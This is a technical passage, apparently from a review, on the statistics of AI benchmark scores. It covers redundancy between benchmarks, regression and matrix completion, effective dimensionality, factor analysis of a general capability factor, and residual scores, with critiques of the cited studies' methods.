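If a suite of 12 benchmarks contains two copies of one benchmark, and neither copy correlates with the other ten, each copy's redundancy is 1/11, or about 0.09, even though the other copy predicts it perfectly. The average is better understood as measuring how typical a benchmark is. Zhang and colleagues partly use it that way, since they recommend a high value for a benchmark meant to represent a whole field and a low value for a specialised one.

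Zhang and colleagues' main finding is that redundancy is higher among weak models. They ranked models by overall score on MMBench, a test of many visual skills, and compared the top 50 with the bottom 50. Nearly all of MMBench's categories were more strongly correlated in the bottom group, where most pairs had correlations above 0.6. They found the same pattern in two other benchmarks. They suggest that weak models improve at everything together as their basic abilities develop, while strong models differ in the harder skills. But correlations also rise when models differ more in overall ability, so a wider spread of ability in the bottom group would have the same effect.

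*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compared 54 benchmarks for AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. It built a set by repeatedly adding the benchmark least correlated with those already chosen. The first 12 all had correlations below 0.7 with one another, and each of the remaining 42 had a correlation of at least 0.7 with one or more of the 12. The paper concludes that about 12 benchmarks capture most of the independent information in the 54, but the 0.7 threshold is too low to support this. A benchmark could be left out even if its closest match among the 12 accounted for only about half the variation in its rankings (0.7² = 0.49).

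*AgentVQA* (2026), a benchmark of visual tasks for agents, appears to be a counterexample to widespread redundancy. Its rankings correlate at 0.67 with those of MMMU-Pro, a general test of reasoning about images, at 0.59 with GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and at 0.44 with ChartQA-Pro, a test of reading charts. The paper takes these values as evidence that general benchmarks do not reliably predict performance as an agent. But it sampled only 150 to 250 questions from each general benchmark. A score of 80% on 150 questions has a standard error of about three points, enough to reorder closely matched models and lower the correlation. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.895 between its spatial-planning questions and part of an interactive benchmark, SpatialWorld. That figure comes from 12 models, so its 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.65 to 0.97.

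Small overlaps in the models tested are a bigger problem in sparse matrices. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found a median absolute correlation of 0.97 between each benchmark in their matrix and the benchmark it correlated with most strongly, but they compared benchmarks with as few as five models in common. With five models and normally distributed scores, two unrelated benchmarks correlate beyond ±0.97 about once in 160 pairs, so the strongest correlation among 100 unrelated candidates would reach that level nearly half the time. Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn about one such pair, GDPval (professional work tasks) and WideSearch (web research), which correlate at 0.99 on five models. All five are leading models, and the strongest overall tends to score highest on both.

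### Predicting a benchmark from all the others

Pairwise correlations miss benchmarks that several others predict jointly. Regression can find them, but a regression with many predictors and few models will also fit random noise. The usual safeguard is to test each prediction on a model left out of the fit. With yᵢ as the real score of model i, ŷᵢ as its prediction and ȳ as the mean score,

leave-one-out R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

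A value of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means the predictions are no better than the mean, and a negative value means they are worse than the mean.

With ridge regression, a version of linear regression that penalises large weights, Navasardyan and Davtyan obtained R² values from 0.32 to 0.73 for their 12 benchmarks, with a median of 0.47. The results do not always match the pairwise correlations:

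| Benchmark | Close neighbour | Spearman correlation | Correlation squared | Leave-one-out R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EmbSpatial | CV-Bench | 0.876 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Where2Place | RefSpatial | 0.860 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| ERQA | RealWorldQA | 0.758 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| RealWorldQA | ERQA | 0.758 | 0.57 | 0.32 |

No single benchmark duplicates ERQA, a test of planning and reasoning for robots, but the others together predict it well. EmbSpatial belongs to the most strongly correlated pair in the suite, yet eleven predictors, including its partner, explain less than half of its variance. This is probably partly because R² depends on scores, while Spearman correlation depends on ranks. The lowest EmbSpatial score, 43.2, is 3.75 standard deviations below the mean and accounts for more than a quarter of the total sum of squares, the denominator of R². A bad prediction for that model would greatly reduce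 R² but barely affect the rank correlation.

Ranks are also easier to reproduce than scores when a benchmark has fewer questions. Zhang and colleagues drew random samples of questions from 18 benchmarks. Half of the questions were typically enough for a correlation of 0.95 with the full ranking, but reproducing the scores with an R² of 0.95 took more than 90% of them.

A low leave-one-out R² can therefore reflect a poor regression as well as distinct content or noise. RealWorldQA has scores for only 42 models, so each regression estimated eleven weights from 41 models. *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026) tested how the number of models used to fit a regression affects its accuracy, predicting each of four benchmarks from 13 or 14 others. The mean absolute error fell from 0.11–0.21 with one model to 0.04–0.10 with the largest samples. Going from 64 to 128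 models reduced it by at most 0.003. Having too few models may therefore explain some of the low R² for RealWorldQA, but probably not all of it.

#### Filling in missing scores

Ordinary regression needs a nearly full matrix, and most public matrices are nearly empty. Zeng and Papailiopoulos used matrix completion instead, which estimates a few numbers for each model and each benchmark from whatever scores are available. They first converted percentages with the logit, log(s / (100 − s)), which stretches out differences near 0 and 100. They then scaled each benchmark to equal variance and fitted

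score of model m on benchmark b ≈ μ + aₘ + c_b + uₘ · v_b

Here μ is the overall mean, aₘ reflects how strong the model is, and c_b reflects how easy the benchmark is. The last term multiplies each of two further numbers for the model by a matching number for the benchmark and adds the two products, which allows some models to do better on some kinds of benchmark. Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose two because, in a simpler version of the method without aₘ and c_b, prediction errors were lowest with two such products and rose with more. They summarise the result by saying that two numbers largely determine a model's scores, although the final predictor uses three per model, including aₘ.

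To test the predictor, they hid half of each model's known scores. The median error was 4.6 points, compared with about 10 for predicting each benchmark's average. The method had a similar error, 4.4 points, on an August 2026 version of the matrix with 129 models and 253 benchmarks. It also beat simple baselines on two independently built matrices. On the larger of these, with 653 models, the median error was 2.9 points, compared with 7.0 for predicting each benchmark's median.

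An error of four or five points is small compared with the gap between a weak model and a strong one, but not compared with the gaps between closely matched models. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos filled in the hidden scores with predictions, they correctly ordered 84% of pairs of models on the same benchmark, and 92% of pairs at least five points apart.

A harder test is to predict a newly released model's scores using data from older models. For 27 such models, the median error was 4.8 points when five of the new model's scores were known and 2.6 points when ten were. These figures understate the prediction error, because Zeng and Papailiopoulos counted each known score as a prediction with zero error. The models had as few as 21 scores each, so with ten known, nearly half of the errors used to compute the median could be these zeros.

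### Effective dimensionality

ED is calculated from the principal components of the benchmark scores. The first component is the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models, and each later one captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. If each benchmark's scores are scaled to a variance of 1, the variances along the components are the eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … of the correlation matrix. A suite of k benchmarks has k eigenvalues, which add up to k.

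Let pᵢ = λᵢ / Σλ be the share of the variance along component i. If m components had equal shares and the others had none, each share would be 1/m, and the squared shares would add up to m × (1/m)², or 1/m. The reciprocal of that sum is m. ED applies the same calculation to unequal shares:

ED = 1 / Σpᵢ² = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

The case of equal correlations makes the formula easier to interpret. The squared eigenvalues of a correlation matrix add up to the same total as its squared entries. If every pair of benchmarks correlates at r, the matrix has k ones on its diagonal and k(k − 1) other entries equal to r, so this total is k + k(k − 1)r². Since the eigenvalues themselves add up to k,

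ED = k² / (k + k(k − 1)r²) = k / (1 + (k − 1)r²)

Six benchmarks with pairwise correlations of 0.8 have an ED of 6 / (1 + 5 × 0.64), or 1.43. This formula resembles the one for the effective number of independent measurements, k / (1 + (k − 1)r), where r is the correlation between the metrics' errors. ED uses the correlation between their scores instead, so it does not indicate how precise the average score is.

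The derivation also works for unequal correlations, with the mean squared correlation in place of r². ED therefore summarizes the pairwise correlations and adds no information to a full table of them. Their average is enough to give an upper bound on ED. In the suite of 12 robotics and spatial benchmarks, the average correlation is 0.487, so the mean squared correlation must be at least 0.487² and ED is at most 3.3.

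#### The Open LLM Leaderboard

Sha and Zhao did not scale the six leaderboard benchmarks to equal variance when they calculated the ED of 1.7, so benchmarks with a wider spread of scores counted for more. Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, used the correlation matrix, which scales them equally, and got 1.78 for all 4,576 models, so scaling makes little difference here. The ED is higher among the strongest models.

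Sha and Zhao removed the six benchmarks one at a time to see how much each affected ED. Removing MMLU-Pro changed ED by less than 0.02. Removing IFEval changed it by 0.30, the most of the six, because IFEval has the weakest correlations with the others, which makes it the hardest to replace in this population.

Sha and Zhao also divide 1.7 by six and conclude that only 28% of the scores carry independent information and that the equivalent of 4.3 scores is redundant, which overstates the redundancy. Six benchmarks that all correlated at 0.69 would have an ED of 1.78, yet a regression on the other five would explain only 63% of the variance in each. The remaining 37% would be partly noise, but some of it could be real differences between models.

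Dividing ED by the number of benchmarks is also a poor way to compare suites of different sizes. For 31 varied benchmarks and 49 leading models, Wang found an ED of 7.12, or 23% of the number of benchmarks. The leaderboard's ratio is higher, at 28%, even though its benchmarks are more strongly correlated, with a typical correlation of 0.69 compared with about 0.33. A baseline of 31 is too high, because even unrelated benchmarks correlate by chance when the number of models is small. Sha and Zhao give the approximate ED of purely random scores as kn / (k + n) for k benchmarks and n models, which gives 19 for Wang's data.

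#### Questions within a benchmark

Most of the 22 ED values that Sha and Zhao report describe single benchmarks. Where results for individual questions were available, they treated each question as a metric that a model either passes or fails. Four of these benchmarks also have a count of the components that are larger than chance would produce:

| Benchmark | Questions × models | ED | Variance on first component | Components above chance |
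|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 1,140 × 153 | 28.9 | 16.5% | 9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 × 134 | 7.9 | 34.4% | 4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,055 × 52 | 6.2 | 37.0% | 3 |
| BFCL | 1,000 × 109 | 1.5 | 81.0% | 3 |

These figures come from the paper's tables, which sometimes differ from its text. According to the text, the first component of SWE-bench Verified explains 50.5% of the variance. That cannot be right for a benchmark with an ED of 7.9, because a component with that share limits ED to 1 / 0.505², or about 3.9.

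BFCL, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, tests whether models can call software functions correctly. It has 20 categories but an ED of 1.5. When Sha and Zhao grouped the categories by correlation, they found seven clusters. One contained simple calls in Python, Java and JavaScript, with correlations up to 0.84. Whether 1.5 or seven is the better figure depends on the purpose, but neither supports the claim that BFCL measures 20 separate abilities.

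BigCodeBench, a set of practical programming tasks, is presented as one kind of test but has by far the highest ED. Much of this is an artefact of pass-or-fail data, which inflate ED. To see how much, Sha and Zhao shuffled each task's results among the models 100 times, which preserves the task's difficulty but destroys the correlations between tasks. Only eight of the real components were larger than 95% of their shuffled counterparts (a related method gives the nine in the table), and not all eight were reproducible. When Sha and Zhao split the models into random halves, the correlation between the halves was 0.86 for the first component, 0.69 for the second, and below 0.5 from the third on.

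Sha and Zhao describe ED as an upper bound on a benchmark's breadth. The BFCL row contradicts this, since its ED is 1.5 but three components are above chance. ED gives little weight to small components, whether or not they are real.

Varied topics also don't guarantee a high ED. A sample of 100 BigCodeBench tasks that all used pandas, a library for handling tables of data, had an ED of about 18, while a sample of 100 tasks spread over seven libraries had an ED of about 19. MMLU-Pro is a more extreme case. Its subjects range from physics to the humanities, but its 14 subject scores have a mean correlation of 0.95 and an ED of 1.1.

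The most one-dimensional result comes from cybersecurity. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) tested ten models on 23 tasks and found that the first component explained 95.25% of the variance, so ED is at most 1.10. No other component exceeded chance. But ten models are very few for such an analysis, and a single model that failed nearly every task could produce a similar result. The paper also warns against treating its correlations between tasks as precise.

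### Reasons for the correlations

The score matrix does not show why BBH and MMLU-Pro have a correlation of 0.96. The two benchmarks may test the same ability, test separate abilities that improve together, or share a flaw, such as a question format that some models handle badly. Sha and Zhao acknowledge that highly correlated items may test distinct capabilities. Navasardyan and Davtyan make no causal claim because they did not change how any model was trained.

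Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted scores on 43 benchmarks after hiding every other benchmark from the same category, such as mathematics or coding. The predictions did not get detectably worse, but they did get worse when the researchers hid every benchmark that correlated with the target at 0.85 or more, whatever its subject. This suggests that much of the shared variation is broader than any one subject, though the experiment cannot show whether that variation comes from a general ability, the amount of training or something else.

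Reading a benchmark's questions can also help explain why its scores correlate weakly with others. Zhang and colleagues compared 37 models on four benchmarks intended to test mathematics with images. The correlations were not particularly strong, and MathVista's were the weakest. Between 30% and 40% of its questions were outside ordinary mathematics, including questions about charts and everyday pictures. After Zhang and colleagues removed these questions, MathVista correlated much more strongly with the other three benchmarks. They call the removed questions noise, but removing them would also have raised the correlations if they accurately tested a different skill, such as reading charts. The correlations can't show whether that skill belongs in a mathematics benchmark, because that depends on how mathematics is defined.

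The score matrix shows which scores were predictable for the models in it. This helps evaluators decide where to spend a limited testing budget, as long as new models resemble the old ones. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that predictions for the newest third of their models were worse when based on the oldest third than on the middle third. They also note that a benchmark with predictable scores can still be worth running, because it can reveal where a model fails or whether it has seen the test questions before. If a developer trained a model heavily on puzzles like those in BBH, a prediction of its MMLU-Pro score from its BBH score would probably be too high, and only running MMLU-Pro would reveal the error.

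## Factor analysis and the general factor in benchmark scores

Factor analysis explains correlations between tests by assuming that a few unobserved quantities, called latent factors, each influence several scores. Psychologists developed the method for human test results. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and proposed that a single factor, general intelligence, influenced performance on all of them. Since 2023 researchers have applied the method to language models, and most have found a general factor that influences scores on nearly all the benchmarks in a suite. They disagree about how many smaller factors exist alongside the general factor and whether the general factor is an ability.

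### Loadings and specific error

Suppose each benchmark's scores have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across models. The factor model for a score on benchmark j is

xⱼ = λⱼ₁f₁ + λⱼ₂f₂ + … + eⱼ

Each language model has its own factor scores f₁, f₂ and so on, which are the same for every benchmark. The loading λⱼ₁ measures how strongly benchmark j depends on the first factor. The last term, eⱼ, is the benchmark's specific error, which is assumed to be uncorrelated with the errors of other benchmarks. The name "error" is slightly misleading, because the term includes any real skill that only benchmark j tests, as well as random noise and wrong answer keys.

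With a single factor of variance 1, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings, and the factor explains λⱼ² of each benchmark's variance. Benchmarks with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 therefore have correlations of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. The loadings can also be calculated from the correlations. For example, 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 is 0.81, the square of the first loading. Three correlations are just enough to determine three loadings, so three benchmarks provide almost no test of the model. Four benchmarks have six correlations but only four loadings, so the model can fit badly. Two common measures of fit are the comparative fit index (CFI), which should be at least 0.90 or 0.95, and the root-mean-square error of approximation (RMSEA), which should be below about 0.08 or 0.10.

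Principal components are weighted sums of the scores with no error term, so, as Kearns points out, the method treats all variation as common to the benchmarks. A quirk in one benchmark's answer format then affects the estimated capabilities. Principal components also explain more variance than factors do, by construction. If four benchmarks each have a loading of 0.7 on one factor, the factor explains 49% of the variance, but the first principal component explains (1 + 3 × 0.49) / 4, or 62%, because it includes some of the benchmark-specific error. With 20 such benchmarks, the component's share falls to 52%.

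### Choosing and rotating factors

Researchers often choose the number of factors by parallel analysis. They generate many random score matrices with as many models and benchmarks as the real one and calculate the eigenvalues of each. They keep the first factor if the largest real eigenvalue exceeds a threshold, usually the 95th percentile of the largest eigenvalues from the random matrices. They then compare the second eigenvalues in the same way, and so on. In *AGC-Bench* (2026), a suite of creativity tests in six domains, the first eigenvalue for 83 models was 4.89, and the threshold from 1,000 random matrices was 1.53.

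The correlations don't determine the factors uniquely. Suppose two mathematics tests correlate at 0.74, two history tests also correlate at 0.74, and each mathematics test correlates at 0.49 with each history test. At least four sets of loadings reproduce these numbers:

| Solution | Loadings of each mathematics test | Loadings of each history test | Correlation between factors |
|---|---|---|---|
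| Unrotated | 0.78 and 0.35 | 0.78 and −0.35 | 0 |
| Rotated, uncorrelated factors | 0.80 and 0.30 | 0.30 and 0.80 | 0 |
| Rotated, correlated factors | 0.86 and 0 | 0 and 0.86 | 0.66 |
| Bifactor | 0.70 general, 0.50 mathematics | 0.70 general, 0.50 history | 0 |

Rotation replaces the factors with combinations of them that fit equally well but are easier to interpret, typically because each test has a high loading on only one. In the third row, a researcher would report two correlated abilities and no general one. The bifactor model in the last row has a general factor for all the tests and one for each group, all uncorrelated. Two mathematics tests share both kinds of factor, so their correlation is 0.7² + 0.5², or 0.74, while a mathematics test and a history test share only the general factor, so their correlation is 0.49. *AI Cartography* (2026) recommends the bifactor model for estimating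 how much each benchmark adds beyond general ability, but doubts that capabilities are really uncorrelated.

The percentage of variance explained also depends on the method. In this example, the first principal component explains 68%, the first unrotated factor 62% and the bifactor model's general factor 49%. The second eigenvalue is only 0.76. In a large sample of models, the eigenvalues of random data are all close to 1, so parallel analysis would keep one factor and miss the division between mathematics and history.

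### Three factors or one

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a broad public suite. They chose three factors using the Hull method, which balances fit against simplicity, and applied a rotation that allows factors to correlate. Together the factors explained 82% of the variance. The researchers labelled them comprehension (33%), language modelling (31%) and reasoning (17%). For example, questions about books and film scripts loaded 0.86 on comprehension and almost zero on reasoning, while GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, loaded 0.96 on reasoning and almost zero on comprehension.

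The factor model fit the data poorly, with a CFI of 0.70 and an RMSEA of 0.26. Burnell and colleagues expected this because they had to estimate more than 100 quantities from 29 models. A Bayesian analysis, which works better with small samples, produced nearly the same three groups of tasks. But it used the same models, and OpenAI's two largest InstructGPT models account for 78% of the variance in the published reasoning scores. They scored 3.58 and 3.11 on the reasoning factor, while the next model scored 1.04. The factor may reflect what was special about those two models more than reasoning in general.

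Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a much larger sample of 591 open models, which remained after they removed near-copies from 3,862. They chose 12 tests to represent four abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence. The correlations between tests averaged 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. However, a factor model with the four abilities under a general factor gave impossible results, including negative variances. Parallel analysis suggested one factor, but one-factor and two-factor models both fitted badly.

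A bifactor model did fit acceptably (CFI = 0.984, RMSEA = 0.089). It had a general factor, a smaller factor for knowledge and reading, and three correlations between the error terms of similar tests. Loadings on the general factor averaged 0.81, and it explained 65.6% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac arrived at this model after the others had failed, and they tested it on the same data, so its fit is weaker evidence than if they had predicted it.

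The general factor leaves 34% of the variance unexplained. The 12 tests had an average reliability of 0.91, so noise makes up about 9% of the total variance. The other 25% reflects repeatable differences between models, some of which the knowledge and reading factor captures.

The two studies found different structures partly because they used different tests. Burnell and colleagues included four tasks that measure how well a model predicts ordinary text, and these had the highest loadings on the language-modelling factor. Ilić and Gignac had no such tasks. Nine of their 12 tests came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and three of those nine used questions from its elementary mathematics section. A suite with so much overlap is likely to produce a strong general factor.

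The other main reason is that Burnell and colleagues used a model that let three factors correlate and did not include a general one (the third row of the table above). Their comprehension scores correlated at 0.43 with language modelling and 0.51 with reasoning, while language modelling and reasoning correlated at 0.22. If a single higher factor were behind all three, comprehension's squared loading on it would be 0.43 × 0.51 / 0.22, or almost exactly 1. One could therefore fit a general factor to these data, but it would be nearly identical to comprehension and would explain only 19% of the variance in language modelling and 26% in reasoning. All of these figures are rough because they come from only 29 models.

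### Later results and a second language

Newer models and harder tests show a similar pattern. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analyzed scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis for 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis indicated one factor, which explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that many current benchmarks measure the same thing.

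For measuring that one thing, ten benchmarks are more than anyone needs. If k benchmarks have equal loadings and independent specific errors, the general factor's share of the variance in their average score is

kλ² / (kλ² + 1 − λ²)

If the general factor explains 75% of the variance in each benchmark's scores (λ² = 0.75), it explains 90% of the variance in the average of three benchmarks and 97% in the average of ten. This calculation treats the remaining 25% of each benchmark's variance as error that averages out, but that part may matter most to someone who needs a model for a particular kind of work.

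*Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (Holm, Hansen and Nielsen, 2024) also found one main factor, using parallel analysis of scores on Danish tests. The study covered 83 models and eight kinds of task, from answering questions for citizenship applicants to summarizing local news. The first principal component explained 75% of the variance. The paper's summary gives 95% for the underlying factor and its results table gives 93%, but these are probably shares of only the variance that the extracted factors explain, since the table's percentages for the first two factors add up to 100.

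Holm and colleagues also analysed an early version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, where the first factor accounted for 97% by the same measure, but parallel analysis still kept two factors. For HELM Lite, a shorter version of HELM, the first factor accounted for 78%, and parallel analysis again kept two. In another large collection of benchmark results, *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports that one factor explains almost 70% of the variance and that parallel analysis keeps up to three. A dominant first factor is therefore common, but "one factor" often means one large factor and some small ones. Safety tests are less uniform. Across 134 models, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found that eight safety benchmarks required three factors.

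### Is the general factor model size?

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used principal components to predict how future models would perform. An ordinary scaling law relates performance to the amount of computation used in training, and it holds for one family of models trained in the same way. Families differ in how efficiently they turn computation into performance. Ruan and colleagues therefore put a step in between:

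capabilities of a model ≈ θ × log(training computation) + ν

logit of its error rate on a new task ≈ β × capabilities + α

θ and ν vary by model family, while β and α are the same for all families. The capabilities are the first few principal components of ordinary benchmark scores, so anyone can calculate them without knowing how a developer trained the model. Across 77 base models (models without later training to follow instructions) from 21 families, the first component explained nearly 80% of the variance in scores, and the first three together explained about 97%.

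Within each family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training computation, with an R² above 0.9. This is weaker evidence than the R² suggests, because developers usually release a family in only three to five sizes, and a line fits most short rising sequences well. More impressively, Ruan and colleagues used models weaker than GPT-3.5 to accurately predict GPT-4's performance on tasks for AI agents.

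The main component tracks model scale closely, and Kearns argues that Ilić and Gignac's general factor is best explained as a proxy for scale. Psychologists' factor models have no term for parameter count, the number of adjustable values in a network, because people have no equivalent. Kearns fitted an ordinary factor model to the scores of 4,395 models on 19 groups of puzzles from BBH. One factor accounted for 72% of the common variance, and the logarithm of the parameter count explained 47% of the differences between models on that factor.

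#### The structured capabilities model

Kearns proposes a structured capabilities model, in which size influences capabilities and capabilities influence scores:

capabilities = w × log(parameters) + residual

transformed scores = loadings × capabilities + specific error

The transformation is a version of the logit that corrects for guessing, log[(s − c) / (1 − s)], where s is the share of correct answers and c is the share expected from guessing. In this model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variance. Kearns sees the dominant factor's disappearance as evidence that it was illusory.

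The thesis also reports a comparison that tests that claim and doesn't support it. With transformed scores but no size term, the shares were 41%, 37% and 14%, almost exactly the same as with it. The transformation broke up the dominant factor, and adding size made hardly any difference. More even shares also don't rule out a general factor. Kearns's factors may correlate with each other, and in the four-test example, two correlated factors fit exactly as well as a general factor with two smaller ones.

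Adding size made the absolute fit slightly worse (the RMSEA rose from 0.062 to 0.068) but improved the Akaike information criterion, which rewards likelihood and penalises extra parameters. The improvement shows that size helps to predict scores, but two other results in the thesis suggest that it does not explain the whole general factor. After Kearns controlled for parameter count, the average correlation between the groups of puzzles fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the first eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34 out of a possible 19, which still indicates a strong common factor. But parameter count does not reflect the amount of training data, so a better measure of scale would probably account for more of this factor.

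Kearns also tested prediction by taking each group of puzzles in turn, estimating capabilities from the other 18, fitting the relationship on the lowest 80% of scores and predicting the highest 20%. The mean squared error averaged 1.156 for the structured capabilities model, 1.473 for principal components and 3.561 for size alone. The structured model did better than principal components on 12 of the 19 groups, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). That test ignored the pairing of results by puzzle group, but a paired test on the published errors is not significant either (p is about 0.18). About 70% of the structured model's average improvement over principal components comes from a single group, puzzles about sequences of events. Both methods clearly did better than size alone, which is another reason to doubt that the general factor is merely the parameter count.

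### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI uses the idea of a single main dimension in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number per model. It fits

score of model m on benchmark b ≈ σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is how sharply scores rise with capability. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. Taking the logit of both sides gives α_b C_m − α_b D_b, which is a one-factor model with α_b as the loading. The fit doesn't need a score for every model on every benchmark, so it can put old models scored on easy benchmarks on the same scale as new ones that get nearly everything right on those benchmarks. Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

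The index's formula predicts that two models of equal capability will get the same score on every benchmark. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), by Greg Burnham of Epoch itself, gives a reason to doubt this. Burnham calculated the principal components of a matrix of benchmark scores. The first was general capability. The second was high for models that did well on agent tasks but poorly on mathematics and tests with images. Burnham called it "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models scored high on it. The pattern may have changed by late 2026, but a single index would hide any difference of this kind.

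### From a general factor to a general ability

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applies an old distinction from psychology to these results. A statistical general factor summarizes the correlations, while a causal one is a single capacity that makes a model good at all the tests. The studies above leave little doubt that language models have a statistical general factor, but this is weak evidence for a causal one, because several other mechanisms produce the same correlations.

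Scale is the simplest explanation for the general factor. Newer and larger models tend to be better at everything, so benchmark scores will be positively correlated in any sample that mixes old and new models. Krakauer found that the first principal component explained 90% of the variance for 19 models on five benchmarks. After Krakauer removed each benchmark's linear trend with release date, the first component explained 77%. Progress over time therefore accounts for part of the factor in this small sample, but some models also tend to score higher across the benchmarks than others released at about the same time.

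Shared training data could also produce the correlations. Developers train on overlapping collections of internet text, and a developer with more or better text will probably see gains on many benchmarks at once. That would suggest the factor reflects general achievement, meaning what models have learned, rather than intelligence. Ilić and Gignac leave open which of the two their factor reflects, and they lacked training-text data for enough models to test the question.

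Overlap between the tests is a third explanation, which Godfrey Thomson proposed for human intelligence in 1916. Suppose a model has N independent skills that vary equally across models, and a test score is the sum of those the test requires. If each test draws on a random fraction p of the skills, the variance of its score is proportional to Np. Two tests share about Np² skills, so their expected correlation is Np² / Np, or p. Tests that each require 80% of the skills would correlate at about 0.8 even though the skills are independent. Such overlap seems plausible for language models, since nearly every benchmark requires a model to read English, follow instructions and give an answer in the right format. A related idea, mutualism, is that developing one skill helps develop others, as might happen if training on computer code also improved mathematics.

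A score matrix cannot separate these explanations, so it is more informative to change a model and compare its scores before and after. If one capacity caused all the scores, changing it should move them all in the same direction. Burnell and colleagues' data include three smaller GPT-3 models and their InstructGPT counterparts of the same size, which OpenAI trained further to follow instructions. All three counterparts had much lower language-modelling scores (the largest fell from 0.10 to −0.99), but their reasoning scores changed by no more than 0.05. These models are old and the comparison was not a controlled experiment, but the result is hard to explain with a single capacity behind every task.

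Krakauer looked for smaller factors by subtracting the first principal component and correlating the remaining scores. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, with a mean of −0.24, which Krakauer interprets as specialisation hidden beneath the general factor. But the negative average mostly follows from the subtraction. All five benchmarks had nearly equal weights in the component, so each model's five remaining scores add up to about zero, and five quantities with equal variances that always add up to zero have an average correlation of exactly −1/4. The positive correlations are more interesting because they suggest two groups of skills, though again from only 19 models. Two harder tests of mathematics and science still correlated at 0.59, and school mathematics correlated with programming at 0.53.

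A general ability should also extend to tests outside the suite that revealed it, but the evidence for this is mixed. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models three tests adapted from neuropsychology, and the combined score correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. But one part, a set of visual pattern puzzles often used to measure human reasoning, correlated at only 0.09 (95% confidence interval roughly −0.57 to 0.68). Holm and colleagues' overall Danish scores correlated at about 0.8 with Danish speakers' preferences for 18 models, but at only about 0.5 with two English leaderboards, which included 12 and 15 of the models they tested. Those samples are too small to show whether the general factors in the two languages are the same.

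## Benchmark scores after general capability is removed

Benchmark scores share a strong general factor, so a test named for truthfulness or spatial reasoning may mostly measure overall capability. To check whether it measures anything else, researchers estimate each model's general capability from other benchmarks, subtract the part of the test score that this estimate predicts, and study the remainder.

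### Partial correlation and residual scores

The remainder is the residual score. Let x be a model's score on the test and g its general capability, both with mean 0 and variance 1 across models, and let r_xg be their correlation. The best straight-line prediction of x is r_xg × g, so

residual score = x − r_xg × g

A positive residual means that the model did better on the test than its capability predicts. The partial correlation between two tests, x and y, is the correlation between their residuals:

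partial correlation = (r_xy − r_xg r_yg) / √[(1 − r_xg²)(1 − r_yg²)]

The product r_xg r_yg is the correlation that general capability alone would produce between two tests. If the tests correlate at 0.8 with each other and each correlates at 0.85 with general capability, the product is 0.85², or 0.7225. The partial correlation is then (0.8 − 0.7225) / (1 − 0.7225), or about 0.28.

This figure depends heavily on how well researchers measure capability. A noisy measure removes too little of capability's effect. If noise made up 10% of the variance in the measure, its correlation with each test would fall from 0.85 to about 0.81, and the partial correlation would be 0.43. Estimating capability from the same tests removes too much. In Krakauer's analysis, for example, subtracting the first principal component made the average remaining correlation negative almost automatically.

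### Robotics and spatial benchmarks

Navasardyan and Davtyan avoided the second problem by estimating capability from nine other benchmarks of general skills, such as reading documents, answering science questions and understanding video. The first principal component of their 12 robotics and spatial benchmarks explained 55.2% of the variance. Across 32 models, that component had a Spearman correlation of 0.952 with the first component of the nine general benchmarks. The robotics suite therefore mainly measures something almost the same as general vision-language capability.

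Removing that capability from each of the 12 benchmarks cut their mean correlation from 0.487 to 0.250, and the number of pairs above 0.5 fell from 34 to 6 out of 66. The second mean ignores signs, so it would not reach zero even if nothing were left. With 51 models, unrelated benchmarks would average about 0.11. Individual pairs changed by very different amounts:

| Pair | Original correlation | Capability removed | Capability removed, 32 models |
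|---|---|---|---|
| EmbSpatial and CV-Bench | 0.876 | 0.784 | 0.836 |
| Where2Place and RefSpatial | 0.860 | 0.801 | 0.773 |
| ERQA and MindCube | 0.656 | 0.613 | 0.658 |
| ERQA and EmbSpatial | 0.729 | 0.197 | −0.095 |
| ERQA and CV-Bench | 0.725 | 0.243 | −0.055 |
| VSI-Bench and BLINK | 0.002 | −0.363 | −0.425 |

The correlations within the two near-duplicate pairs barely changed, so general capability does not explain them. Navasardyan and Davtyan conclude that each pair measures one specific ability. A shared format could also contribute, since both pointing tests require the model to give image coordinates. ERQA's correlations with EmbSpatial and CV-Bench were mostly due to general capability, and they disappeared among the 32 models with the most complete general scores. The analysis of all 51 models estimated missing general scores, and this noisier measure may have removed too little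 of general capability's effect.

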